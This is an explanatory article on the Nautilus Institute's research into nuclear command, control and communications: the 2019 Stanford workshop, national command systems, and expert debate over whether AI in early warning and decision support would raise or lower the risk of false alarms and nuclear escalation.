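# The Nautilus Institute and its work on AI risks to nuclear command and control

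## The Nautilus Institute and the nuclear command systems it studies

The Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability is a small public policy think tank in Berkeley, California. Peter Hayes and Lyuba Zarsky founded it in 1992, and most of its work since then has concerned energy, the environment and nuclear weapons in Northeast Asia. In the late 2010s it began studying how nuclear-armed states command their weapons and whether new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), would make that command safer or more dangerous.

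Hayes, an Australian, helped start Friends of the Earth in his home country in the 1970s. He later earned a doctorate in energy and resources at the University of California, Berkeley, with a thesis on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in Northeast Asia. The Nautilus Institute's *Staff* page lists him as executive director and as an honorary professor at Sydney University. Zarsky, whom SourceWatch's *Nautilus Institute* page names as co-founder, worked on international investment and sustainable development.

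Energy and weapons are linked in this region because a country short of electricity has a reason to want reactors, and a reactor program can lead to a bomb. The Nautilus Institute's *History* page describes a network of energy experts from China, Japan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas, and a wind power project that gave villagers in Unhari, North Korea, light at night. The MacArthur Foundation says on its *About Peter's Work* page that Hayes's windmills demonstrated a viable alternative to nuclear power. The institute goes further and counts the project among the ways it reduced the danger of nuclear war in Korea. One village project is weak evidence for either claim, but it did show that a private American group could build something in North Korea with North Korean cooperation.

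The Nautilus Institute gives its legal name as Nautilus of America, Inc. Siviq's *Nautilus of America Inc* page, which reproduces figures from its tax filings, dates that corporation to 1981. In 2019 it took in $880,190 and spent $702,508. The Nautilus Institute's *990 Form FY2001* (2011) shows higher revenue, about $2.35 million, for the year to June 2002. Its revenue in 2024 was $90,000, and it now has one employee. It still publishes, and in October 2026 it posted an essay by Hayes on international law and nuclear weapons in Korea.

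### How the institute works

States count nuclear command systems among their most closely guarded secrets, and a think tank has no right to see them. The institute therefore brings together people who have run such systems and outside scholars, and supplements their knowledge with public records. Its main meeting on the subject, at Stanford in January 2019, produced *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), an overview that illustrates this method fairly well.

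The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Serving and retired officers can therefore speak more freely than they could on the record. However, when the overview attributes a view to "one participant", readers cannot tell whether the speaker's knowledge of missile command came from experience or from reading.

Researchers can check such talk against the public record. The American record is good because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government documents. One of the institute's finds concerns August 1976, when a crisis broke out over the trimming of a poplar tree in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Drawing partly on a State Department research paper released under the act, Hayes and colleagues write that President Gerald Ford authorized the American commander on the spot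 to attack North Korean barracks if anyone interfered with the tree cutting. They think this could have restarted the Korean War, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, and they add that studies of nuclear near misses never list the incident. Researchers have much less to go on for most other countries, and Hayes told the meeting that outsiders must be modest in what they claim.

The institute's reports carry a notice that the views in them don't necessarily reflect its position, and that it seeks a range of opinion to find common ground. So a claim in a Nautilus paper is best credited to the paper's author.

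### From sensor to weapon

Specialists call these systems NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The term covers the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. By some estimates the American version contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The easiest way to understand it is to follow one alert through it, roughly as *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes.

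An early warning system consists of sensors and the analysts who interpret their data. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's engines, ground radars track the rocket as it climbs, and airborne radars can fill gaps in the coverage. Software searches the data for signs of a missile launch and automatically generates an alert when the readings cross preset thresholds. In the United States, it does so only if at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat.

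That rule exists because a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). In a hypothetical example, a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a sensor system catches 99 percent of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will produce about a hundred false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If two such systems must agree and their errors are independent, they will both raise a false alarm on only one day in a million, and about 90 percent of their joint alarms will be real. However, the chance of missing a real attack roughly doubles, from 1 percent to 2 percent. The Stanford participants discussed people's tendency to underestimate how likely a false positive is.

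The alert next goes to command centers such as the National Military Command Center, which must identify the object and work out where it is heading. Software does most of the calculation here too. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the raw feeds, and other programs calculate each missile's path, its likely target and the time left before impact. Human analysts check the results. Russia seems to rely more on automation. According to Hayes and colleagues' summary of the Stanford discussion, algorithms there interpret the sensor data automatically, and the person monitoring them rarely needs to step in. Participants also worried that the algorithms did not cover natural phenomena that nobody had studied.

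If the threat looks real, the leader is told. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so most of that time may be gone before the president hears about it. Software in the command centers sets out the options and their likely consequences. This is decision support, which is software that gathers, filters or interprets information for a commander who still makes the decision.

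Once the president has decided, software composes the order as a coded message that the forces can authenticate. The message then has to reach them, perhaps during an attack. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves, so the Navy broadcasts to them from about ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world. If an enemy destroys command centers on the ground, E-6B Mercury aircraft can relay the order from the air. The receiving crew checks that the message is genuine and prepares the weapon. Some weapons also carry a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming without the right code.

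The whole chain must ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never go off otherwise. Specialists call this the always-never problem. Positive control, the "always" half, makes sure a valid order reaches the weapon and the weapon works. Negative control, the "never" half, guards against accident, theft and unauthorized use. Strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who never received the code because the capital was destroyed.

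Leaders can get around that last difficulty by giving subordinates authority to use nuclear weapons, either in advance or during a crisis, as Ford may have done in Korea in 1976. This delegation strengthens positive control, since an enemy can no longer disable the arsenal by killing one person, but it weakens negative control, since more people can start a nuclear war. States differ in how much they delegate, and a single state may delegate more for some weapons than for others. A government may keep physical locks on its land-based missiles while leaving a submarine crew able to fire without them. Participants at Stanford argued that every nuclear-armed state plans to hand over control at some point, regardless of its laws, and that the interesting question is when it would do so.

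Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and the same is true to varying degrees in other countries. This sharing of sensors, links or bases is called entanglement. The danger is clearest with a communications satellite that carries both ordinary military traffic and nuclear orders. An enemy in a conventional war might shoot it down to slow the movement of tanks and ships. The country that owns the satellite would lose part of its nuclear command and could not tell whether the enemy had intended that.

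A government in that position might conclude that it should use its nuclear weapons before it loses the ability to order their use. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Fragile command systems weaken stability because they give an enemy a reason to attack them and their owner a reason to act early. If the systems can survive an attack, the owner can wait, and the enemy gains little by going first.

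Where would AI come in? Programs already act at nearly every step above, but largely by applying thresholds and calculations that people fixed in advance. Saltini and colleagues see room for machine learning, which finds patterns in data for itself, at most of the same points:

- Among the sensors, it could separate normal activity from a possible launch more quickly.
- During assessment, it could combine data from many sensors and tell real warheads from decoys.
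- For the leader and the leader's staff, it could recommend courses of action, and it could keep re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives.
- In communications, it could find routes for messages through damaged or jammed networks.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI was central to modernizing the nuclear command system and that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use. There is little evidence beyond such statements. Much of the system is classified, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on official documents and other open literature to infer where AI might be used.

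They expect AI to reduce false positives by combining sensor data, and it might. But the two-sensor rule is strong because the sensors are independent. If satellite and radar data both pass through one model before anyone sees them, a single flaw in that model could corrupt both. In the invented example above, the chance that an alarm is real could then fall from nine in ten back toward one in a hundred, while the people reading the screen still believed that two sources had confirmed it.

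### Partners, money and a change of name

The institute had long experience with Korea and publishes its special reports through its established outlet, the Nautilus Asia Peace and Security Network (NAPSNet). For the nuclear command work, it partnered with two organizations whose people knew Washington and Silicon Valley better.

The Preventive Defense Project was a research effort at Stanford and Harvard led by two former US secretaries of defense, William Perry and Ashton Carter. CISAC, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the project's main activity as "track-two" dialogue, in which well-connected private citizens talk to foreign political and military leaders, including Russian and Chinese ones. Carter had argued in 1985 that command systems matter as much for deterrence as the weapons do. The project's executive director, Deborah Gordon, helped write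 the 2019 overview and retired from Stanford that August, according to CISAC's *Deborah C. Gordon* page.

The other partner was Technology for Global Security, or Tech4GS, which Giving Compass describes as a start-up non-profit in Palo Alto that tried to bridge the gap between the technology community and government. Co-founder Philip Reiner's career fits that description. According to his Institute for Security and Technology page, he worked at the Pentagon and at the military contractor Raytheon, then served as senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff.

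The money came from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy. The grants on the MacArthur Foundation's *Nautilus Institute* page show how the subject grew:

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $150,000 | Study how improvements to American NC3 bear on the future arsenal |
| 2017 | $600,000 | Draft an international code of conduct for NC3 |
| 2018 | $50,000 | Examine how social media "storms" might affect early warning |
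| 2019 | $600,000 | Study the personal accountability of people who operate nuclear weapons |
| 2021 | $250,000 | General support, with a focus on nuclear command and control |

None of these descriptions mentions AI. The largest grant of the period, $981,000 in 2018, funded work on energy security and the Korean Peninsula. The institute also depended heavily on MacArthur. The MacArthur grants it won from 2016 to 2021 totaled $2.96 million, while its total revenue over those six years was about $3.12 million. Payments may not have arrived in the years of the awards, but there can't have been much other income.

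The three organizations prepared the overview of the Stanford meeting together, and Nautilus and Tech4GS published it simultaneously in May 2019 under a license that allows free reuse. The specialist papers followed on both websites over the following months.

One partner on those papers, Technology for Global Security, announced on July 30, 2020, that it would relaunch that day as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). IST now keeps the 2019 papers, which predate the new name, in its archive. Sources differ on its founding date. The 2020 announcement puts the start four years earlier, in 2016, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gives 2017. IST has kept working on nuclear command, and its later reports deal with AI directly. In September 2026 it opened a center for technology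 and strategic stability named after Perry and former Secretary of State George Shultz.

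## The 2019 Stanford workshop and its papers on national command systems

Nautilus and its two partners held their main meeting on nuclear command on January 22 and 23, 2019, at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. Hayes and colleagues call it a workshop of fifty experts, but in their appendix they count about thirty experts plus observers from relevant agencies, so the higher figure probably includes the observers. The participants wrote 29 papers on subjects from Israeli secrecy to the American power grid.

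Hayes opened the meeting by explaining why it would cover the whole world, not only the United States. Outsiders had no up-to-date descriptions of most national systems, and nobody knew much about how those systems affect strategic stability. Since all these systems face some of the same problems, their operators might also be able to share solutions.

He counted fifteen systems worth studying. Nine belong to the nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Five belong to NATO members that host American nuclear bombs (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey), and the last is South Africa's, which it dismantled along with its weapons. The workshop covered ten. Judging by the list of papers, these were the systems of the nine nuclear-armed states and Turkey. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken 2019) counts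 eighteen, leaving out South Africa and adding Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, whose radars and intelligence posts help the American system work.

An improvement in one country's command system can calm its rivals or frighten them, so its effect on stability is hard to predict. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command-and-Control in the Quantum Era*, points out that Americans tend to hold two views of better American command without noticing that they conflict. They think rivals should welcome it because it makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but they also describe it as a force multiplier, which lets the same number of weapons do more damage. A rival who hears the second argument has little reason to feel reassured by the first.

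Sharing solutions has proved difficult too. Participants said that the United States had tried without success to share permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. Pakistan turned down a similar offer because accepting it might have revealed how its weapons work. Hayes suggested starting with more modest steps, including a common vocabulary, a shared library of documents, better hotlines and a voluntary code of conduct.

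### The argument about complexity

Participants repeatedly raised concerns about complexity, beginning with software. Each part of a mechanical system costs money and takes up room, which limits the system's size, but programmers can add functions almost without limit. Each new function may interact with the existing ones, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of functions. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, reports that some people count as many as 160 systems in American nuclear command. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 160 make 12,720. The systems in most of those pairs probably never affect each other, but engineers can't test every pair to find out which do.

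A large system can therefore fail even when all its parts work. Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, gives the example of airliners that collide in midair. A nuclear version might begin with one country putting its bombers on alert as a precaution. A rival's satellites correctly detect the activity, and the rival raises its own alert level, as its rules require. The first country's satellites then detect that change. Both countries are now closer to war, although no sensor or program has malfunctioned.

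If that is right, a commander can't judge the system by checking its parts. Hayes and colleagues conclude that nuclear commanders are "currently unable to fully understand" how their own systems work. The evidence for this strong claim is mostly American. Larsen describes how the US Air Force added a new system whenever someone identified a need, until it had a "spaghetti bowl" that no rational analyst would have designed. Even the number of systems is uncertain. General Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's nuclear forces, put it at 107 in 2017, while one workshop paper gave 109.

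Hayes and colleagues' main example of modernization going wrong is FAB-T, the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals. The Pentagon wanted them to carry protected satellite messages for both nuclear and ordinary airborne command. Developers wrote 1.3 million lines of code between 2002 and 2010, and the project produced more than a hundred anomaly reports. In a later evaluation, software problems kept the terminals from receiving emergency action messages, which carry nuclear orders. Some messages that did get through were corrupted.

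FAB-T is good evidence that a large program built for many kinds of user will accumulate errors, even in its most important function. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because these were ordinary bugs that testers found. Testing a terminal would not reveal failures that arise when every part works.

Some participants replied that modernization need not add complexity, because engineers could build radically simpler systems that would still let a president reach the forces during a nuclear attack. Hayes and colleagues say the idea caught many people's attention, but they give no design and admit that each country would have to work out what "simple" means. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2019) describes a more concrete option, a bare-bones backup that would stay offline and secret until an emergency. Harvey thinks it is worth considering despite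 what he calls serious downsides.

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) credits conservative engineering with having prevented nuclear catastrophe so far, and she calls for less technology. Two published summaries of her essay differ on how much less. According to the Nautilus summary, designers stayed safe by keeping software out of critical functions. In the summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Leveson credits them only with avoiding "unnecessarily complex software", which would leave room for small, well-understood programs. The historical claim is hard to test because Hayes thinks luck may explain some of the escapes from catastrophe as well as good management does.

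The bigger obstacle to simplicity may be that presidents now want more from the system. Harvey compares a Cold War president's task to a multiple-choice test: missiles are coming, and the president has minutes to pick one of four retaliatory options. He thinks a modern crisis is more likely to start with one or two nuclear explosions during a regional war, which he compares to an essay test. The president would want to know whether the attack was an accident, how the conventional fighting was going, what allies were saying and, as Harvey imagines it, "Where are my wife and kids?" Answering such questions takes secure video links, far more bandwidth and many more people on the line.

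Davis (2019) argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that modernization should put more emphasis on assured control and on avoiding accidents and "ill-informed or unwise" use. These aims conflict because a simple system is easier to control but may leave the leader who relies on it with very little information.

Participants discussed AI as one of several new technologies, alongside quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and cyberattack. They thought it might improve early warning and speed up data processing. They also said that machine learning was mostly untested and unpredictable outside the laboratory, and that an adversary could exploit its weaknesses. Hayes and colleagues record a "loud warning", repeated many times, about exaggerated claims for AI, and they expected that people would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future.

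Machine learning has since spread beyond the laboratory, so part of that judgment is out of date. But nuclear command has to work in conditions that nobody can reproduce in peacetime, and a program trained on past data would have no examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from.

### Who decides

The American president alone can order nuclear use, so senior officers have no veto, although they could refuse an order at their own legal risk. Harvey adds that the order may first go to any of several people, depending on the circumstances, including the secretary of defense and the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command center. Participants debated whether a second person should have to consent, mainly because they feared an ill-informed president more than a mad one. Opponents answered that every extra person slows the decision, and participants found no arrangement that was clearly best.

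Russia requires more than one person to authorize a nuclear launch, at least on paper. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) describes three briefcases, held by the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Permission to launch takes effect only when command posts receive code from at least two of the briefcases. Ryabikhin, a researcher who once served in the Soviet Air Force, doesn't say whether one of the two must be the president's.

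Participants found Britain's system, the subject of a paper by John Gower, unusually simple. According to Hayes and colleagues, Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the prime minister decides on their use without any formal role for the military. Each prime minister also writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, who may open it only after exhausting a long series of checks. The letter provides instructions in case nobody in London is alive to send any, a problem for which the United States maintains a fleet of aircraft. The drawback is that the prime minister must decide in advance, without knowing who attacked or why.

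Feroz Khan covered Pakistan, where civilians are nominally in charge but the army holds the power. Pakistan intends its nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces. Its limited early warning and lack of real-time surveillance give it a reason to use them early. For the threat to be believable, units in the field must be able to fire. But once the weapons leave storage, militants might seize them, a crew might make a mistake, or India might strike first. One participant argued that Pakistan's leaders would keep central control until the moment of use. The group judged this impossible in practice because nobody in the capital can supervise the arming of a weapon on a battlefield.

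North Korea, the subject of Myeongguk Cheon's paper, was the hardest case to assess. Participants could not say who would decide if Kim Jong Un were dead or out of contact, or how much authority a unit receives when it is given a warhead. Some thought the worry should instead be North Korea's lack of a long-range early warning system. Without one, its leaders have no good way in a tense moment to reassure themselves that an attack is not under way, even if their chain of command is perfectly obedient.

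Fiona Cunningham wrote the paper on China. Hayes and colleagues report that the Communist Party's Central Military Commission alone directs the country's nuclear forces. If a missile unit loses contact, the command can send a liaison officer in person. China has also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes an unauthorized launch difficult. It could not keep them apart on a submarine that patrols with armed missiles in peacetime. Participants disagreed about whether China still puts preventing unauthorized use ahead of ensuring that its forces survive an attack.

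### How much is left to algorithms

Russia deliberately chose to rely heavily on software for early warning. The system's designers first planned to give the warning satellites a visual channel so that an operator could assess the situation independently of the automatic channel, but they later removed it. According to Ryabikhin, the chief designers reasoned that highly qualified professionals write the algorithm and keep verifying and improving it, while an operator has less training and may be in a poor emotional state. The system now changes the threat level by itself. The operator reports that the system has issued a warning and may argue that the warning is wrong.

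The designers were right that frightened people make mistakes, but their reasoning assumes that they foresaw the situation, and Ryabikhin concedes that they can't foresee everything. He recalls that the sun's changing behavior caused problems for the Russian software for some time. An operator with no independent picture has little basis for objecting to the software's conclusion. Ryabikhin also insists that the process is impossible without people, and Harvey lists "man in the loop" operation among the American safeguards against hackers. Both countries can therefore truthfully say that a human is involved, but that is little evidence of what the human can see or stop.

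Russia also has a backup called Perimeter, which Western media call the Dead Hand. It is meant to guarantee retaliation after an enemy has destroyed the normal chain of command. It launches special rockets that broadcast the order to fire to any surviving missiles. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs the system's central component.

A reader's comment beneath Ryabikhin's paper disputes this, quoting a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who served on the General Staff and helped design Soviet nuclear command. In Yarynich's account, a crew in a hardened bunker sends the order, and only if the leadership has given preliminary authorization, the crew has lost all contact with it, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions. Yarynich's version deserves more trust because he worked on the system, though the system may have changed since he described it.

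### Many systems in one crisis

Most of the national papers examine a single country. Bracken, a Yale professor who reviewed the papers after the meeting, argues that this approach misses the main danger. Satellites, missile defenses, cyber operations and intelligence sharing now link the national systems, which together behave in ways that no government designed. The superpowers learned from several crises during the Cold War, but newer nuclear states have had much less practice, and nobody has seen how three or four of these systems would behave together in a severe crisis.

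Bracken also doubts that leaders know what their own forces are doing. In 1961 American officers assured the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that the nuclear forces were safe and reliable. McNamara sent an assistant, Adam Yarmolinsky, to check. Yarmolinsky found widespread violations of the rule requiring two people to be present, poor use of the locks on warheads, and live tactical weapons moving freely near the border with the Soviet bloc. That same year, French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, who ordered the hasty detonation of a nuclear device at a Saharan test site so that the rebels could not capture it.

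Bracken says he "would bet" that the same gap between headquarters and the field exists today. He cites a later American case, from 2007, in which crews moved live nuclear cruise missiles without knowing they were live. He gives no similar evidence for the other eight nuclear states, though his bet is a reasonable one. He proposes that governments run stress tests on their command systems, as regulators do with banks.

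Hayes had already raised the problem of interacting systems in 2015, when he wrote of a "meta-system" of nine national commands. His remedy was partly to slow it down. Governments have spent billions of dollars to give leaders more information faster, but Hayes argues that if a submarine's missile arrives five to fifteen minutes after the first warning, more data may only make a leader falsely confident. He would keep nuclear and conventional weapons and their command systems apart, maintain backups that don't depend on computer networks, and give rivals impartial information from third parties. Slowing down is easier for a country whose weapons can survive a first strike, while Pakistan or North Korea might think it would invite an attack on them.

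Hayes's essay on quantum technology describes how this pressure for speed could grow. He expects quantum computers to threaten the codes that authenticate nuclear orders and unlock weapons, and he doubts that the weaker nuclear states could rebuild their systems in time. The threat is probably narrower than he suggests, because the known quantum attacks are most dangerous to public-key encryption, which lets two parties set up a secret over an open line. They do much less damage to long codes that both ends already hold.

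Hayes's point about sensors is more worrying. If quantum devices could find submerged submarines and underground command posts, a country might have seconds instead of minutes to save its forces, and it might hand decisions to AI because people would be too slow. Hayes calls all of this guesswork, and it rests on the artificial assumption that nothing else changes.

### The 1976 crisis and the limits of the evidence

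The neglected crisis over a poplar tree in Korea began on August 18, 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two Americans who were trying to trim it. The United States responded with Operation Paul Bunyan, in which a large force went in to cut the tree down while bombers flew overhead and warships waited offshore. Drawing on the State Department research paper that Nautilus obtained, *The August 1976 Incident Revisited* (Hayes 2018) adds that American forces had moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. It also reports that General Richard Stilwell, the commander in Korea, took over the only two secure telephone lines into the country and had Styrofoam cups put over the microphones, so the White House could listen to his command post but could not talk back.

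Hayes warns that if the attack on the North Korean barracks had gone ahead, nuclear shells would have been in the middle of the fighting, and Washington could not have intervened unless Stilwell removed the cups. The story is strong evidence that a general can cut a president out with very simple means, but it is less clear that nuclear war was close. Ford had delegated authority for an artillery attack on a barracks, and Hayes himself writes that Stilwell expected to have time to consult Washington before the fighting spread. Several more things would have had to go wrong before North Korean troops overran the nuclear shells or a desperate commander asked to use them.

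Hayes and colleagues suspect that archives hold many more such incidents, since people who operate these systems may keep quiet for decades for fear of prosecution. Secrecy also limited what outside authors could include in the workshop's papers, and officials with clearances often don't know what outsiders have learned about the other side. The organizers concede that the meeting focused on command and control and did not examine communications in depth. This is a considerable gap, given that FAB-T failed at receiving messages and Stilwell silenced the White House by covering a telephone.

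## The study of AI in China's nuclear command, and later research

Secrecy is an even bigger problem in research on China, which publishes very little about how it commands its nuclear weapons. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, worked around this by reading Chinese military textbooks, official commentaries and engineering papers. Her report, which Nautilus and Technology for Global Security published that September, deals with AI more directly than any other paper from the Stanford workshop, though it also covers cloud computing, 5G mobile networks and quantum communications.

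Elsa Kania, then a research fellow at Georgetown University, notes that the United States had to modernize decades-old command systems, while China was still building many of its systems for the first time. China's nuclear force had long relied on land-based missiles under the Rocket Force, a branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China was adding submarines and planning a bomber, and both would need new communications. Kania reasons that a country with little old equipment to work around might be more willing to adopt new technology, partly to make up for its weaknesses.

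Early warning was the most important weakness. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having weapons left to fire after an attack. Its strategists feared a false negative, in which an enemy with better weapons struck the missile force before anyone noticed. Kania found less concern about false positives, with which the American and Russian militaries have more experience. Her sources include Chinese textbooks and a 2018 essay by the researcher Lora Saalman on the fear of false negatives.

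One of those textbooks, from the PLA's National Defense University, describes rapid response as "a prerequisite for second strikes" and recommends keeping missile units on high alert. Kania thinks this may point toward launch on warning, but she could not confirm it. Under that policy, a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Such a change would make false alarms far more dangerous, because a country that launches on warning has only minutes to discover a mistake, less time than it would have if it stored its warheads apart from its missiles.

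Kania expected AI to be useful to China for combining sensor data for early warning, identifying objects in satellite images, advising commanders, and helping missiles find their targets.

### What Kania documented and what she inferred

The evidence that the PLA wanted AI is solid. In 2016 the military's Joint Staff Department asked for AI in the command system for joint operations, and in 2017 Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its operations. The technology company Baidu and a state-owned electronics group set up a laboratory for intelligent command and control. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university published papers on neural networks that classify satellite images, and Chinese companies launched satellites with AI chips that process data on board.

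None of this is evidence about nuclear command in particular. The Rocket Force also operates conventional missiles, so an engineer's work on satellite images there may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Kania also cites press reports that the navy would give its nuclear submarines software to reduce the commander's mental burden. She suggests the software might build on research into identifying sonar targets, which would help a captain fight but has no part in authorizing a launch.

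Kania mainly explains why China would want to use AI for early warning, the most important of the four uses. China wanted better warning, and algorithms are good at finding patterns in sensor data. A state-owned company showed new warning radars and satellites at an air show in 2018 and promised that they would merge data from many sources, but Kania found little technical information beyond the company's advertising.

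She found no "unambiguous evidence" that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command system or would do so soon, and she called AI's effect on false positives and false negatives "difficult to ascertain". Better warning might give China's leaders more confidence, which could calm a crisis. But AI makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and it has little data to learn from in this field. She was firmer about quantum communications, whose signals are fragile. She thought it unwise to rely on them for nuclear command until someone had shown that they could survive an attack.

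### How much an alarm is worth

Kania was right that outsiders could not work out AI's effect on false alarms, but they can at least use simple arithmetic to identify which numbers they would need. The example below uses invented figures and draws on Sam Savage's false-positives calculator from the 2019 workshop.

Most alarms can be false simply because attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of two sensors. Suppose a warning system takes regular readings, and an attack is under way during one in 10,000 of them. (The real figure is surely far lower.) If the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the readings taken when there is no attack, a million readings will produce 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only 9 percent of its alerts would be real.

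| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed per million readings | False alarms per million readings | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |

Raising detection to 99.9 percent cuts missed attacks by a factor of ten, which is what a government afraid of a surprise attack would want. But it barely helps a leader who has just received an alert and must decide whether to believe it. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent helps that leader much more.

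The last row of the table shows a common trade-off, in which lowering the alarm threshold catches fainter attacks but also more harmless events. AI may reduce both kinds of error by separating attacks from noise better, but somebody still has to set the threshold. If Kania read the Chinese strategists correctly, they would be tempted to use any improvement to miss fewer attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. So even an outsider who had the algorithm would not know its effect on false alarms without knowing which error its owners feared more.

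The starting probability of an attack matters just as much. If a crisis is so severe that an attack is under way during one reading in 100, 91 percent of the first system's alerts are real, even though its sensors and software are the same. A leader who misjudges how likely the enemy is to attack will therefore also misjudge how likely an alert is to be real.

A system's error rates are also hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, testers need about 30,000 independent readings without a false alarm, which they can collect in peacetime. To be equally confident that the system misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, they need about 3,000 attacks, all of them detected. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so testers have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations instead.

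Older warning software has this problem too, but engineers wrote its rules and can trace why it raised an alarm. A learned system may fail when a real attack doesn't resemble its training examples. The attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, with decoys and jamming, after the enemy had destroyed some sensors. Readings from quiet periods are also limited as training data, since unusual conditions cause many false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported American missiles that did not exist. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite that incident as a warning about immature systems. They also describe a common worry that history offers too few nuclear crises to train AI on.

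### The argument over AI in early warning

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues for using AI in early warning. He notes that American early warning is already highly automated, so AI should be compared with the software in use today. AI could check infrared and radar data against records of earlier missile launches and quickly add intelligence about whether an adversary's forces are on alert. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the existing risk.

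Long's point about earlier launches answers part of the data problem, because a program can learn from them what a rising missile looks like, but not what a large attack looks like. Adding intelligence about alert levels adjusts the starting probability, and the example above showed that this can make a very large difference. It could help a great deal, but it could also mislead, since a frightened rival may put its forces on alert without planning to attack. Long gives no error rates, so "modest" is his expert judgment, and nobody outside government can check it.

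AI might also detect an attack sooner, giving the leader more time to think. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), accepts this but warns that faster systems may also speed up the fighting and put pressure on leaders to decide sooner. Sethi recalls that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time. Participants at the roundtable for which Long wrote his essay similarly said that delay leaves room for diplomacy.

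Some objections to AI would remain even if the false-alarm rate fell. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) worries most about AI in the systems around nuclear command, such as intelligence analysis. An error there could pass from one program to the next, and a leader might never learn that AI had shaped a briefing. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgment, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

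Some evidence suggests that people may instead trust these systems too little. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, ran an exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in which players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The organizers added AI in stages, first to merge data, then to support decisions, and then to choose targets. Players had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. Some would keep the AI running during a crisis to measure its accuracy, but did not want to act on its advice. The exercise is weak evidence about a real president, because no lives were at stake and the players included AI researchers who asked searching technical questions. Wehsener and colleagues say that decision makers without that background would probably have behaved very differently.

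Experts disagree about whether AI is already inside nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner (2025) say in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer from IST, that it has been there for decades. Shanahan wrote in the same month that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. Most of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Mishra and Reiner count as AI programs that follow fixed rules, including those that identify missile launches, while Shanahan seems to mean newer models.

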